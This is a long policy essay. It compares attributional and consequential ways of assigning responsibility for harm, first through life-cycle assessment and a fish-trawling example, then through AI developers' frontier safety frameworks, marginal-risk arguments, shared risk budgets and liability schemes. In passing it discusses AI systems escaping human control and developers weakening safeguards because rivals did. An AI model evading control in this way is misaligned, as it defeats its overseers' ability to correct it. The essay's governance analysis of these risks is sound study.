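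The charge of inconsistency is strong, since it is hard to defend a fuel company that reports the emissions of its farmers' tractors but ignores the forest that its demand helps to clear. The claim that every kind of responsibility is consequential is weaker, because it uses "consequences" in two senses. Damage to the seabed is a consequence of trawling, but it is a consequence of buying fish only if the purchase leads to more trawling. An attributional account can add up the first kind of consequence without measuring the second. Schaubroeck rejects the claim for a different reason, arguing that people can also be accountable for something because of their role or involvement in it.

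Weidema and colleagues also argue that several parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Ordinary moral judgement supports this. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is fully to blame. Schaubroeck agrees, and adds that each party may have limited power to change things. A farmer responds to existing demand but can choose whether to keep chickens in cages, while shoppers can buy only what is on sale.

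Money works differently from blame, though. A court might hold both lifeguards liable for the full €300,000 it awards the swimmer's family, but the family would collect that sum only once, because there was only one death. Anyone who turns responsibility into charges has to decide whether the charges express blame or divide up a harm, because only shares of blame can add up to more than 100 per cent.

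### Why consequences may not be enough

Brander and colleagues agree that only a consequential assessment is right for judging a decision, but they argue that the attributional account is also necessary, for two reasons. First, marginal figures are not additive, and can sum to 450 kg in a market that emits 315 kg. Second, a consequential study needs a decision to assess, and the method doesn't determine which decisions to assess.

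A food company that sells fish could change its suppliers, its packaging or its vans, campaign for a marine reserve, or close down. If failing to act counts, the company is responsible for every harm it could have prevented, including harms that other people cause, and it could never list them all. This problem would remain even if a model could perfectly predict the effects of any decision the company thought of.

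Schaubroeck thinks the problem is smaller in practice because each study looks at only a few decisions, such as whether to buy a car. He also objects to Brander and colleagues' claim that "being unaware of all the possible options does not limit responsibility", and asks whether anyone would blame a company for not using an ingredient it had never heard of. He would limit responsibility to a "sphere of knowledge and influence", although he thinks companies should perhaps know about the more obvious alternatives.

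That is sensible, but somebody still has to choose which decisions to study. An attributional account helps by showing which parts of the supply chain do the most damage. But a company could instead start by asking where its money or expertise would achieve most, as Weidema's position implies, and it might find the best options outside its supply chain. So the argument shows that a company needs some rule for where to start looking, but not that it has to start with its supply chain. The practical advantage of using the supply chain is that outsiders can check whether a company has left part of it out. If a company defines its own sphere of influence instead, it can claim to have very little influence.

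Some duties don't come from particular decisions. Brander and colleagues borrow the term "role responsibility" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it for continuing care of the kind parents owe their children. They suggest that producers may have a similar role as stewards of their supply chains. A consequentialist could reply that such roles are useful, because children do better when particular adults have to look after them. That may well be true, but it justifies the role by its results over many years, and an assessment of one decision doesn't measure those. Role responsibility can therefore be compatible with consequentialist ethics and still require a different kind of account.

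### The company that buys trawled fish

Brander and colleagues propose a "coupled" account. A company first uses an attributional method to define what it is responsible for and to set a target. Then, before it acts, it uses a consequential method to check whether each option would reduce total harm. Their example, adapted from Weidema and colleagues, is the food company, which buys wild fish from boats that drag heavy nets along the seabed.

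The tonnages and areas here are invented. Suppose the company buys 1,000 tonnes of fish a year and trawling disturbs 2 hectares of seabed per tonne. Its attributional account is then 2,000 hectares. It sets a target of halving this within two years. (A more sophisticated target would start from how much trawling the fishing ground can sustain and give the company a share of that.)

Farmed fish would cost only slightly more and would reduce the trawling in the company's account to zero. But the consequential check shows that other food companies would probably buy the wild fish, because it is cheaper, so the boats would go on trawling. The company instead works with the trawler operator to introduce less damaging gear. The table assumes that this gear halves the area disturbed, and adds a third option.

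| Option | Company's account afterwards | Change in total seabed disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy farmed fish | 0 ha | 0 ha |
| Pay for better gear on the boats that supply it | 1,000 ha | −1,000 ha |
| Pay for better gear on another fleet, which lands 3,000 tonnes | 2,000 ha | −3,000 ha |

The zero for farmed fish depends on other buyers taking the whole catch. That is realistic if a quota fixes the catch and the fish always sells. Otherwise the price will fall a little and the boats will land less. By the earlier formula, if *s* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.75, the catch falls by a quarter of the company's 1,000 tonnes. Switching would then spare 500 hectares, while the account improves by 2,000.

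The third option is a problem for the coupled account, because it achieves the most but brings the company no closer to its target. Brander and colleagues credit Ekvall with pointing this out. A similar problem arises when a manufacturer sells a detergent that works in cold water, since its customers' savings may not appear in the manufacturer's inventory. Brander and colleagues suggest reporting a gross figure, which is the inventory, and a net figure, which adjusts the inventory for changes elsewhere. For the food company, these would be 2,000 hectares and minus 1,000 hectares. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol now advises against this kind of netting. Reporting the inventory and the changes elsewhere as separate figures would give the company credit for its work without suggesting that it restores seabed.

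The first step can also include impacts that a company can't influence, and Brander and colleagues suggest screening those out. That would weaken their own argument for additivity, because if every company dropped the items it couldn't influence, some of the harm might appear in nobody's account. Keeping those items but giving them low priority would be safer. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standard for value-chain emissions is closer to this, since under it companies should prioritise activities where they could influence reductions.

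### Whether the attributional account is optional

Weidema and his co-authors replied in *Social responsibility is always consequential* (2019) that Brander and colleagues had not directly challenged their central conclusion. This is true of half the conclusion, since both sides think a company must consider the consequences of its decisions. But Weidema and colleagues had also written that a company "may additionally" take responsibility for the rest of its chain. Brander and colleagues directly challenge this by arguing that it must, even if their arguments don't fully establish the claim.

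Brander answers in *Attributional and consequential methods are both necessary for managing responsibility* (2019) that managing responsibility includes deciding what falls within a company's scope and setting targets, as well as making decisions. Scope and targets are unnecessary if responsibility is only about choosing well between options, but someone who has to tell a thousand companies how much each should cut probably needs them.

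Schaubroeck disputes even that, calling it artificial to split a global target among industries that are so closely connected. He thinks authorities could set targets without requiring them to add up to the global one. This could work for a government that controls all the important measures, since it could model them together and choose a combination that keeps total emissions within the limit, without calculating anyone's share. It is less practical when companies act separately, because each has to know how much it may emit before it can tell whether it has done enough. The attributional account is then hard to replace, more because companies need to coordinate than because of moral theory.

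Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, generally refer to national inventories of emissions, which are attributional. Brander and colleagues point out that governments don't have to check the measures they adopt with a consequential method. A country could meet its target by closing a steelworks and importing the steel, and global emissions might even rise.

Using both methods is different from mixing them in one calculation. Brander and colleagues discuss Yi Yang's 2016 proposal to start with an attributional study, find the worst stages, and then replace some of its average data with marginal data. They like the first step but object that the modified study, though typical of much practice, would neither add up to the total nor estimate the whole change. Schaubroeck advises doing both kinds of study if resources allow, and giving priority to the consequential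 one if they don't.

### Why one number can't meet both of Rodrigues's conditions

The coupled account also addresses the two conditions that Rodrigues and co-workers set in 2006, that shares of responsibility sum to total harm and that a party's share falls only when total harm falls. The fish example shows how these conditions conflict. Suppose the fleet disturbs 20,000 hectares a year, with 2,000 in the food company's account and 18,000 in other buyers' accounts. The company then switches to farmed fish, and the other buyers buy the whole catch.

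If the accounts assign hectares to whoever buys the fish, the company's share drops to zero and the other buyers' shares rise to a total of 20,000. The sum is right, but the company's share has fallen without any benefit to the seabed. If the company has to keep its 2,000 hectares, the second condition holds for it, but the accounts sum to 22,000. To restore the total, the other buyers would have to be assigned no hectares for the extra fish they bought.

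The same conflict arises whatever the numbers. If two situations have the same total harm, the second condition means that no party's share can be lower in one than in the other, so every share must be the same in both. Each party's share can therefore depend only on the total, not on who bought what.

Weidema and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the two conditions mutually exclusive. A rule that charges each of four buyers a quarter of the total, whatever they buy, would satisfy both. But it would charge a buyer who gave up trawled fish the same as one who doubled its order, so it doesn't measure what each has done. The earlier exception, for burdens strictly proportional to output, holds only while one party changes at a time. If one buyer cuts its order by ten tonnes and another raises its order by ten, the total stays the same but the first buyer's share still falls.

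Brander and colleagues say their approach meets both conditions by using a separate method for each. This is true of a company that follows the procedure, because the check would stop it from choosing farmed fish merely to improve its account. But the attributional figure still falls to zero if the company ignores the check, so readers are protected only if they see both results.

### How people can abuse each method

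Ekvall considers it abuse to use an assessment to block or delay a decision that would help the environment, or to defend one that would harm it. Attributional accounts are easiest to abuse by changing suppliers. The food company could switch to farmed fish and announce that it had eliminated trawling from its products, without any benefit to the seabed.

Its gain is limited. Its account can't fall below zero, and if every buyer reports under the same rules, other accounts rise by the same 2,000 hectares, so anyone who adds them up will see that the total hasn't changed. The risk is greater when some buyers don't report, because the fish can then disappear from the accounts.

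Companies can also try to influence the rules, and Schaubroeck warns that attributional assessment invites such lobbying. A favourable allocation key could benefit a whole industry for years without any company breaking a rule.

Consequential accounts are more vulnerable to the choice of baseline. Suppose better gear reduces the area the fleet disturbs from 20,000 to 19,000 hectares. If the fleet would otherwise have continued as before, the company has saved 1,000 hectares. But if the company claims that the fleet was about to expand and disturb 24,000 hectares, it can report saving 5,000. Nobody can observe an expansion that didn't happen, and no other account rises to reveal the exaggeration. The owner of a new farm who starts with dirty manure practices to earn a bigger tax credit does something worse, because the farm actually produces the extra emissions.

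An opponent of the new gear can use the same weakness by assuming that the fleet would have bought the gear anyway and concluding that paying for it achieves nothing. Because consequential results depend so much on assumptions, Ekvall considers them somewhat easier to abuse than attributional ones, though he expects the difference to shrink a little if consequential practice becomes better established.

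Exaggerated baselines are probably the more dangerous problem when credits permit harm elsewhere. If the company sells its 5,000 hectares of credit to another fleet, which then trawls 5,000 hectares more, the real saving of 1,000 hectares becomes a net loss of 4,000. A change of supplier may be wasted effort, but in the fish example it doesn't make the damage worse.

The coupled account reduces this danger because it uses the consequential result to check an option, not to earn credits. A company might still use a generous baseline to get a useless option past the check, but it couldn't subtract the imaginary savings from its account. Even so, the company that pays for the study shouldn't set the baseline. Ekvall similarly thinks analysts should choose between the two methods by discussing with clients what the clients want to learn, but have to judge the risk of abuse for themselves.

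## How AI developers' safety frameworks count risk that rivals would also create

If a food company stops buying trawled fish, just as much seabed may be trawled, because other companies buy the catch. AI developers similarly argue that if one of them holds back a dangerous model, a rival may release a comparable one with weaker safeguards, so holding back could achieve nothing. A developer that accepts this argument will judge its models differently from one that considers only how dangerous they are.

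The companies set out their positions in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would make their most advanced ("frontier") models dangerous and the safeguards they would then require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea in 2023, counts twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

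Four large developers have safety frameworks: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Meta announced its current version in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's current version is the oldest of the four. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI was still applying the existing framework's thresholds in September.

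### Comparing a model with older tools

Anyone can find some dangerous information in a library, so a model that only repeats it adds little risk. All four developers allow for this by comparing their models with a world that lacks today's AI:

- OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
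- Google DeepMind counts additional harm from misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI".
- Meta compares the cost and time of a cyberattack with what would be feasible without frontier AI.
- Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

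OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean a comparison with a world that has no modern AI, though readers could take it to mean a world that lacks only OpenAI. If five rivals released equally capable models tomorrow, the baseline of 2021 tools would stay the same, so OpenAI's model would still cross the threshold. These tests therefore come closest to the gross charge, the risk a developer's systems pose when assessed alone.

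A fixed date also keeps the standard from drifting. If developers compared each new model with the best one already on sale, a long series of small improvements could make attacks far easier without any single release looking like a large step.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is past progress. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if the company estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that whatever was holding progress back might continue to do so. The clarification also makes the test easier to check, because nobody can observe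 how fast research would have gone without AI.

### How "marginal risk" entered the debate

Comparing a model with its alternatives became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much more it helps someone make a weapon, for example, than closed models or existing technology such as a search engine would. They considered it insufficient to show only that the model could help.

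Kapoor and colleagues proposed that analysts first describe the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Analysts would then look for evidence of extra risk from open models, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to do this for several kinds of misuse. Later in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also compared risk with and without open models, and recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them.

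That debate was mainly about a whole class of models. A government deciding whether to restrict open weights can ask what would happen if nobody released them. When a single company uses the term, it usually asks what would happen if it alone held back. For misuse, one company holding back will often make much less difference than all of them doing so, because an attacker can use another company's model.

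The frameworks include part of the earlier idea as a "net new" test. OpenAI and Meta focus on harms that people could not cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without advanced AI. OpenAI credits Meta's first framework as one of its sources for these criteria.

### What a rival's release can change

The developers treat rivals' models differently when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough.

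| Developer | What rivals' models can affect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | Overall risk does not rise meaningfully; OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Whether it accepts the remaining risk of misuse, and how much security it considers adequate | Similar models are public and have weaker safeguards; for security, its protection at least matches theirs |
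| Anthropic | Whether it goes ahead although industry-wide risk is high | It analyses competitors and benefits; its board and trust approve if the argument plays a major role |
| Meta | Its expectations and evaluations, through a "reference class" of comparable models | Mitigations must still bring a high-risk model down to "moderate or lower" before deployment |

OpenAI's safety framework has the most explicit clause. If the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when it appeared.

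The conditions don't let a developer simply copy a careless rival, but they may not prevent safeguards from declining across the industry. If one company releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, every other developer with the same clause could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than that company's, and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should stop this, but each developer could argue that its own change adds little risk once the unprotected model is available.

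Even without the special clause, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't specify how much this baseline may affect an ordinary decision, or whether OpenAI would announce that effect.

Google DeepMind's rule is looser. The company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The rule does not require the company to announce when it relies on this argument. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April update an improvement but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

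Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the considerations when it assesses deployment safeguards for systems that could automate AI research or undermine human control, though in both cases it still compares its security with that of similar models. Leaving rivals out of the deployment assessment is sensible because a system that pursues aims its developers didn't intend can do damage even if a rival's system is just as bad, so a second such system adds another chance of disaster. By contrast, a criminal who already has an unprotected model gains little from a second one.

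### How Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic once made a more absolute promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI, the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

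The third version of Anthropic's safety framework, first released in February 2026, separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It may also use a "marginal risk analysis" to argue that its systems add relatively little risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

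Whether the word "unavoidably" applies to a rival's release depends on whose choices are considered. Anthropic may be unable to prevent the release, but the rival could, and perhaps a government that regulates both companies could too.

The policy limits how the company uses the argument. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Its regular risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if Anthropic's marginal contribution is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, uses the phrase "you should see the other guy" to sum up the situation where the absolute risk is significant but Anthropic's marginal contribution is small.

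If industry-wide risk is high and the marginal argument helps justify going ahead, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

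Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its own work until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
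- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall standard, again delaying if necessary.

When a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic's strictest commitments apply where a delay is most likely to reduce risk, or least likely to leave the company behind a careless rival. It makes no similar commitment for a close race against a company with weak safeguards, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, but that leaves the decision to the company at the time.

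### Without modern AI, or without one developer

People often say that a model "adds little risk" without saying what they are comparing it with. They may mean that existing tools are already as useful to an attacker, or that a rival would have supplied the same capability anyway, and evidence for one claim does not support the other.

Suppose a new model lets a novice attacker do in one month what would take a year with the tools of 2021, and a rival will release an equally capable model three months later. The new model saves the attacker eleven months of work compared with the older tools, but releasing it mainly gives attackers this help three months sooner than if its developer had held it back.

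Even a comparison with the rival's original schedule assumes that the rival's plans would stay the same if the developer didn't release its model. The rival might instead rush out a model with weaker safeguards to win the developer's customers, in which case abstaining could make matters worse. Or the rival might have been hurrying only to keep up, and would wait a year if the developer abstained. In that case, the developer's decision to release also brings the rival's model forward, so its consequences are larger than the comparison suggests.

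A tester can compare a new model with those rivals have already released by measuring how capable the released models are and how easily users get around their safeguards. OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's rule on misuse use this comparison. Anthropic's case for changing its policy relies instead on a forecast of what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Only the forecast corresponds to the counterfactual charge, which is the total risk with a developer minus the total risk without it, after rivals have responded to its absence.

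If no rival has released a comparable model, OpenAI's clause doesn't apply, even when a release is likely next month. A company that uses forecasts could rely on that expected release today. The forecast may be more relevant to the decision, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

### The case for considering rivals' responses

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release will change. Weidema made the same argument for basing life-cycle assessments on consequences, and Anthropic applies it to a developer's decision to pause. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also becomes unable to do safety research or use its position for the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

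Google DeepMind adds that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Strong protection against theft, for example, achieves little if a thief can get an equally capable model from a company with poor security.

These arguments are sound if the predictions behind them are right, but a developer knows much less about its rivals than a grid operator knows about power plants. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its competitor scenarios applies. A developer also benefits from predicting that its rivals will be fast and careless, much as a company claiming credit for better fishing gear benefits from exaggerating how much the fleet would have expanded without it.

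Rivals' behaviour also depends partly on developers' forecasts of each other. If every developer releases a model because it expects the others to, all their predictions may come true, even though each would have waited if the others had. Commitments that depend on what competitors do could help prevent this, provided companies can check that their rivals are keeping them. Anthropic therefore wants developers to make their safety work easier for others to verify.

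### The case for absolute measures

Outsiders can check an absolute measure more easily because they don't have to predict a competitor's release schedule. Researchers can ask one group of novices to attempt a laboratory task with the model and another with only older tools, then compare how far each group gets. They still have to choose the tasks and decide how much help is too much.

An absolute measure also doesn't excuse every developer at once. Suppose five companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that without its model, an attacker would have used another company's, so its marginal contribution is close to zero. Yet the attack would have been much harder if none of the five had released a model. OpenAI recognises this danger, since it promises to stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

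The four companies have endorsed an absolute rule before. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including these four, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

Such a test can slow a company down, as it did with OpenAI's Astra model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When testers then tried to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it did not cite rivals' models to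 justify the release. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one decision how the company would act if a careless rival had released a similar system first.

Anthropic's retreat from its earlier promise shows the main weakness of absolute rules, which is that a company may keep one only until it believes it would lose too much by falling behind. The company also can't use an absolute measure to work out whether a pause would make anyone safer.

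Anthropic's present approach includes both the absolute risk and the risk the company itself adds, somewhat as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposes to keep a company's emissions inventory separate from the effects of its actions. Readers should be able to see when Anthropic considers the absolute risk high, even if the company argues that it adds little to it. But disclosure doesn't limit the risk, because the company may report a high risk and still go ahead.

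### What the law requires, and the missing shared limit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, based mainly on measurable capabilities, and to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable with a margin for error. This test is largely absolute, since it judges each developer's model on its own risks. The chapter also allows some comparisons between models. A developer may be able to skip certain outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already considered acceptable, so matching a rival's unacceptably risky model would not qualify.

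California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses what is already available as a baseline for catastrophic risk. Its definition leaves out information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes the systems behind chatbots. A developer can therefore exclude information because a textbook contains it, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework that applies parts of its existing approach to the California law and the EU code.

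Neither the four company frameworks nor the EU code nor SB 53 sets a risk budget shared among developers. Anthropic's reasoning comes closest, because it says that what matters to society is the risk from the whole ecosystem. It would like independent bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. But it doesn't propose a limit on total risk or a way to divide that limit among developers.

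Current rules therefore don't divide the actual total risk into attributed shares, one for each developer, that add up to the total. Each company compares its own models with its own thresholds, so each new company adds another allowance of risk. Ten developers could each keep their risk at a level they consider acceptable while the total exceeded what any of them would accept.

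## Charging AI developers against a shared risk budget, with numbers

Under a single limit on total risk, a new AI company would no longer bring an extra allowance. Suppose a regulator sets that limit at a 1.0 per cent chance of catastrophe a year for all developers combined and wants to charge each for its part. All the risk figures in the examples are illustrative, including the cap, which makes the arithmetic easy but is very lax. According to the literature surveyed in *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's policy by the think tank IAPS, the maximum tolerable frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people is between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion a year.

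### Three developers with similar models

Suppose one developer's model creates a 1.0 per cent risk of catastrophe because it could help attackers. A second developer then releases a similar model, but the total risk rises only to 1.2 per cent, because most people who would misuse the new model could already use the old one. A third developer's model raises the total to 1.3 per cent.

| Developers | Actual total | Sum of gross charges | Sum of counterfactual charges | Equal attributed share, each |
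|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Two | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Three | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.43% |

With three developers, each gross charge is 1.0 per cent, since any one of the models would create that much risk on its own. Each counterfactual charge is 0.1 per cent, because removing one developer lowers the total risk from 1.3 to 1.2 per cent. Each attributed share is a third of the 1.3 per cent total, or about 0.43 per cent.

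The total is over the cap, but a regulator who added up the counterfactual charges would get 0.3 per cent and conclude that the industry was well under it. That sum falls as more developers arrive, even though the danger grows. In the market with four suppliers, marginal charges overstated emissions, giving 450 kg when the actual total was 315 kg. Here they understate the risk because the models are close substitutes.

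*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an extreme version. Ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Their counterfactual charges sum to zero, because for each person, the other nine would have released it anyway. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which averages the damage each person's release adds over all possible release orders and assigns each person a million units.

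### Harm that needs two systems

Gross charges at least show that a risk exists when models are substitutes, but they miss it completely when an attack needs two developers' systems together. Suppose the pair creates a risk of 1 per cent and neither system is dangerous alone. Both gross charges are then zero. Removing either system would remove the whole risk, so each counterfactual charge is 1 per cent and the two sum to 2 per cent.

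In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think an attacker would probably gain something from using two risky models together, because models can have complementary strengths.

They also describe a legal example in which both methods give zero. A worker works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If exposure at one mine alone would have been harmless, each mine's gross charge is zero. Each mine's counterfactual charge is also zero, because the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

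So neither gross nor counterfactual charges automatically add up to the total. Only a rule that starts from the total and divides it can guarantee that they do.

The methods nearly agree when risks are independent. Williams and colleagues point out that if one system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding another like it could double the risk. Three such systems with independent failures would create a total risk of 2.97 per cent. Gross charges would sum to 3.0 per cent and counterfactual charges to 2.94 per cent. The choice of method therefore matters much less for loss of control than for misuse, unless the systems fail for a common reason or help each other after escaping.

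Independence may also explain why nuclear regulators can manage with a separate limit for each plant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in Britain, the annual risk of death from a single plant is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Every new plant brings its own allowance, but if accidents at different plants are mostly independent, anyone can estimate the total risk by adding up the plants' risks.

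### Choosing a rule to divide the total

Equal shares are reasonable for three identical developers, but real developers differ. Suppose a large, careful company on its own would create a 0.4 per cent risk, a small, careless one on its own would create a 1.0 per cent risk, and together they create a 1.1 per cent risk. The large company earns 80 per cent of their combined revenue.

| Rule | Careful company | Careless company |
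|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| In proportion to gross risk | 0.31% | 0.79% |
| Shapley value | 0.25% | 0.85% |
| In proportion to revenue | 0.88% | 0.22% |

Every row adds up to 1.1 per cent, just as every allocation key preserved the heat-and-power plant's total emissions. The careful company's charge still varies by a factor of more than three. Revenue is the easiest key to audit but probably the worst to use, because it assigns most of the risk to the company that causes less of it.

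The careful company's Shapley value is 0.25 per cent, the average of the 0.4 per cent it adds if the regulator counts it first and the 0.1 per cent it adds if it comes second. This method needs a risk estimate for every possible combination of developers, which means three estimates for two developers and 1,023 for ten. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025), which compares ways of dividing risk within banks, names the computing effort as the method's main drawback. For AI, the bigger difficulty is that nobody has the estimates. Dividing the total in proportion to gross risk needs only one estimate for each developer and one for the whole industry, and in this example it gives fairly similar shares.

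Any rule also gives companies a reason to change their structure. If two of the three identical developers merge and keep both models running, the total risk stays the same, but their combined Shapley share falls from 0.87 to 0.75 per cent and the remaining developer's rises from 0.43 to 0.55 per cent.

Bank regulators faced the same task after the 2008 crisis. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, argued that regulators have to calibrate their tools for the whole financial system but apply them to individual institutions, so they need a way to divide the system's risk among those institutions. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010) used game theory to calculate shares that add up exactly to the system's total risk.

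Researchers have begun to use Shapley values for AI risk too, though not to divide it among companies. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the risk of an extreme event among the actions of interacting AI agents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the increase in risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks among the factors in each attack scenario.

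### What others have proposed for AI developers

The phrase "risk budget" already appears in work on AI, but usually for a budget inside one organisation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that a developer could "spend" its tolerated risk on different capabilities, for example by allowing more risk from cyber misuse if it wants to concentrate on coding. *CENTRY* (2026) splits a system's budget among its datasets, hardware and models. Neither paper divides a total risk budget among competing developers.

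The closest published rule applies after a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a company can't pay for all the damage it caused, the other frontier companies should cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. If the damage is $500 billion and the responsible company can pay only $100 billion, two rivals, one three times as risky as the other, would pay $300 billion and $100 billion. This would give each company a reason to watch the others.

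Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue. All three measure size, so a company that improved its safeguards wouldn't pay less unless the formula also included a measure of those safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds on which each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that reflects an independent assessment of its safety practices.

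Other liability proposals use different dividing rules:

- Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would let victims recover the full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model or its predecessors. That developer could then recover part of the money from the others according to their "proportionate causal contribution". The bill is mainly about companies that worked on the same line of models, not competitors that released similar ones.
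- Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would follow the nuclear industry and make the developer exclusively liable to third parties, up to a limit. This is the simplest rule of all, since one party carries the entire share.

Charging developers before a catastrophe is closer to what a risk budget needs than charging them afterwards. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge each developer a fee based on its estimated risk. The fees are meant to encourage the right amount of care, but they don't by themselves keep total risk below a limit.

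Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits to use it. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits per unit of computing. With a risk multiplier of 1.5, for example, a run that uses 100 units would need 150 permits. The permits would add up to the cap by design, and computing power is easy to meter. But as Christoph says, "Compute is not harm". The same number of permits could correspond to a total risk of 1.3 per cent if the developers' risks overlap, or 2.97 per cent if they are independent. *Risk Contracts*, a forum post, instead proposes a market in permission to cause risk.

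*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to monitoring risk across the industry. Mehta proposes scoring each system that companies use internally by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach, then combining the scores across companies so that a coordinator can tighten controls when risk builds up. Autonomy and reach are measured relative to the most extreme system in the industry, so an unchanged model's score falls if a rival releases a much more autonomous system. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for adjusting controls, but it would make the combined score unsuitable for comparison with a fixed cap.

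People have proposed many ways to make developers pay, but a worked-out rule for dividing one total among competitors before anything goes wrong is much harder to find.

### How much risk rivals would replace

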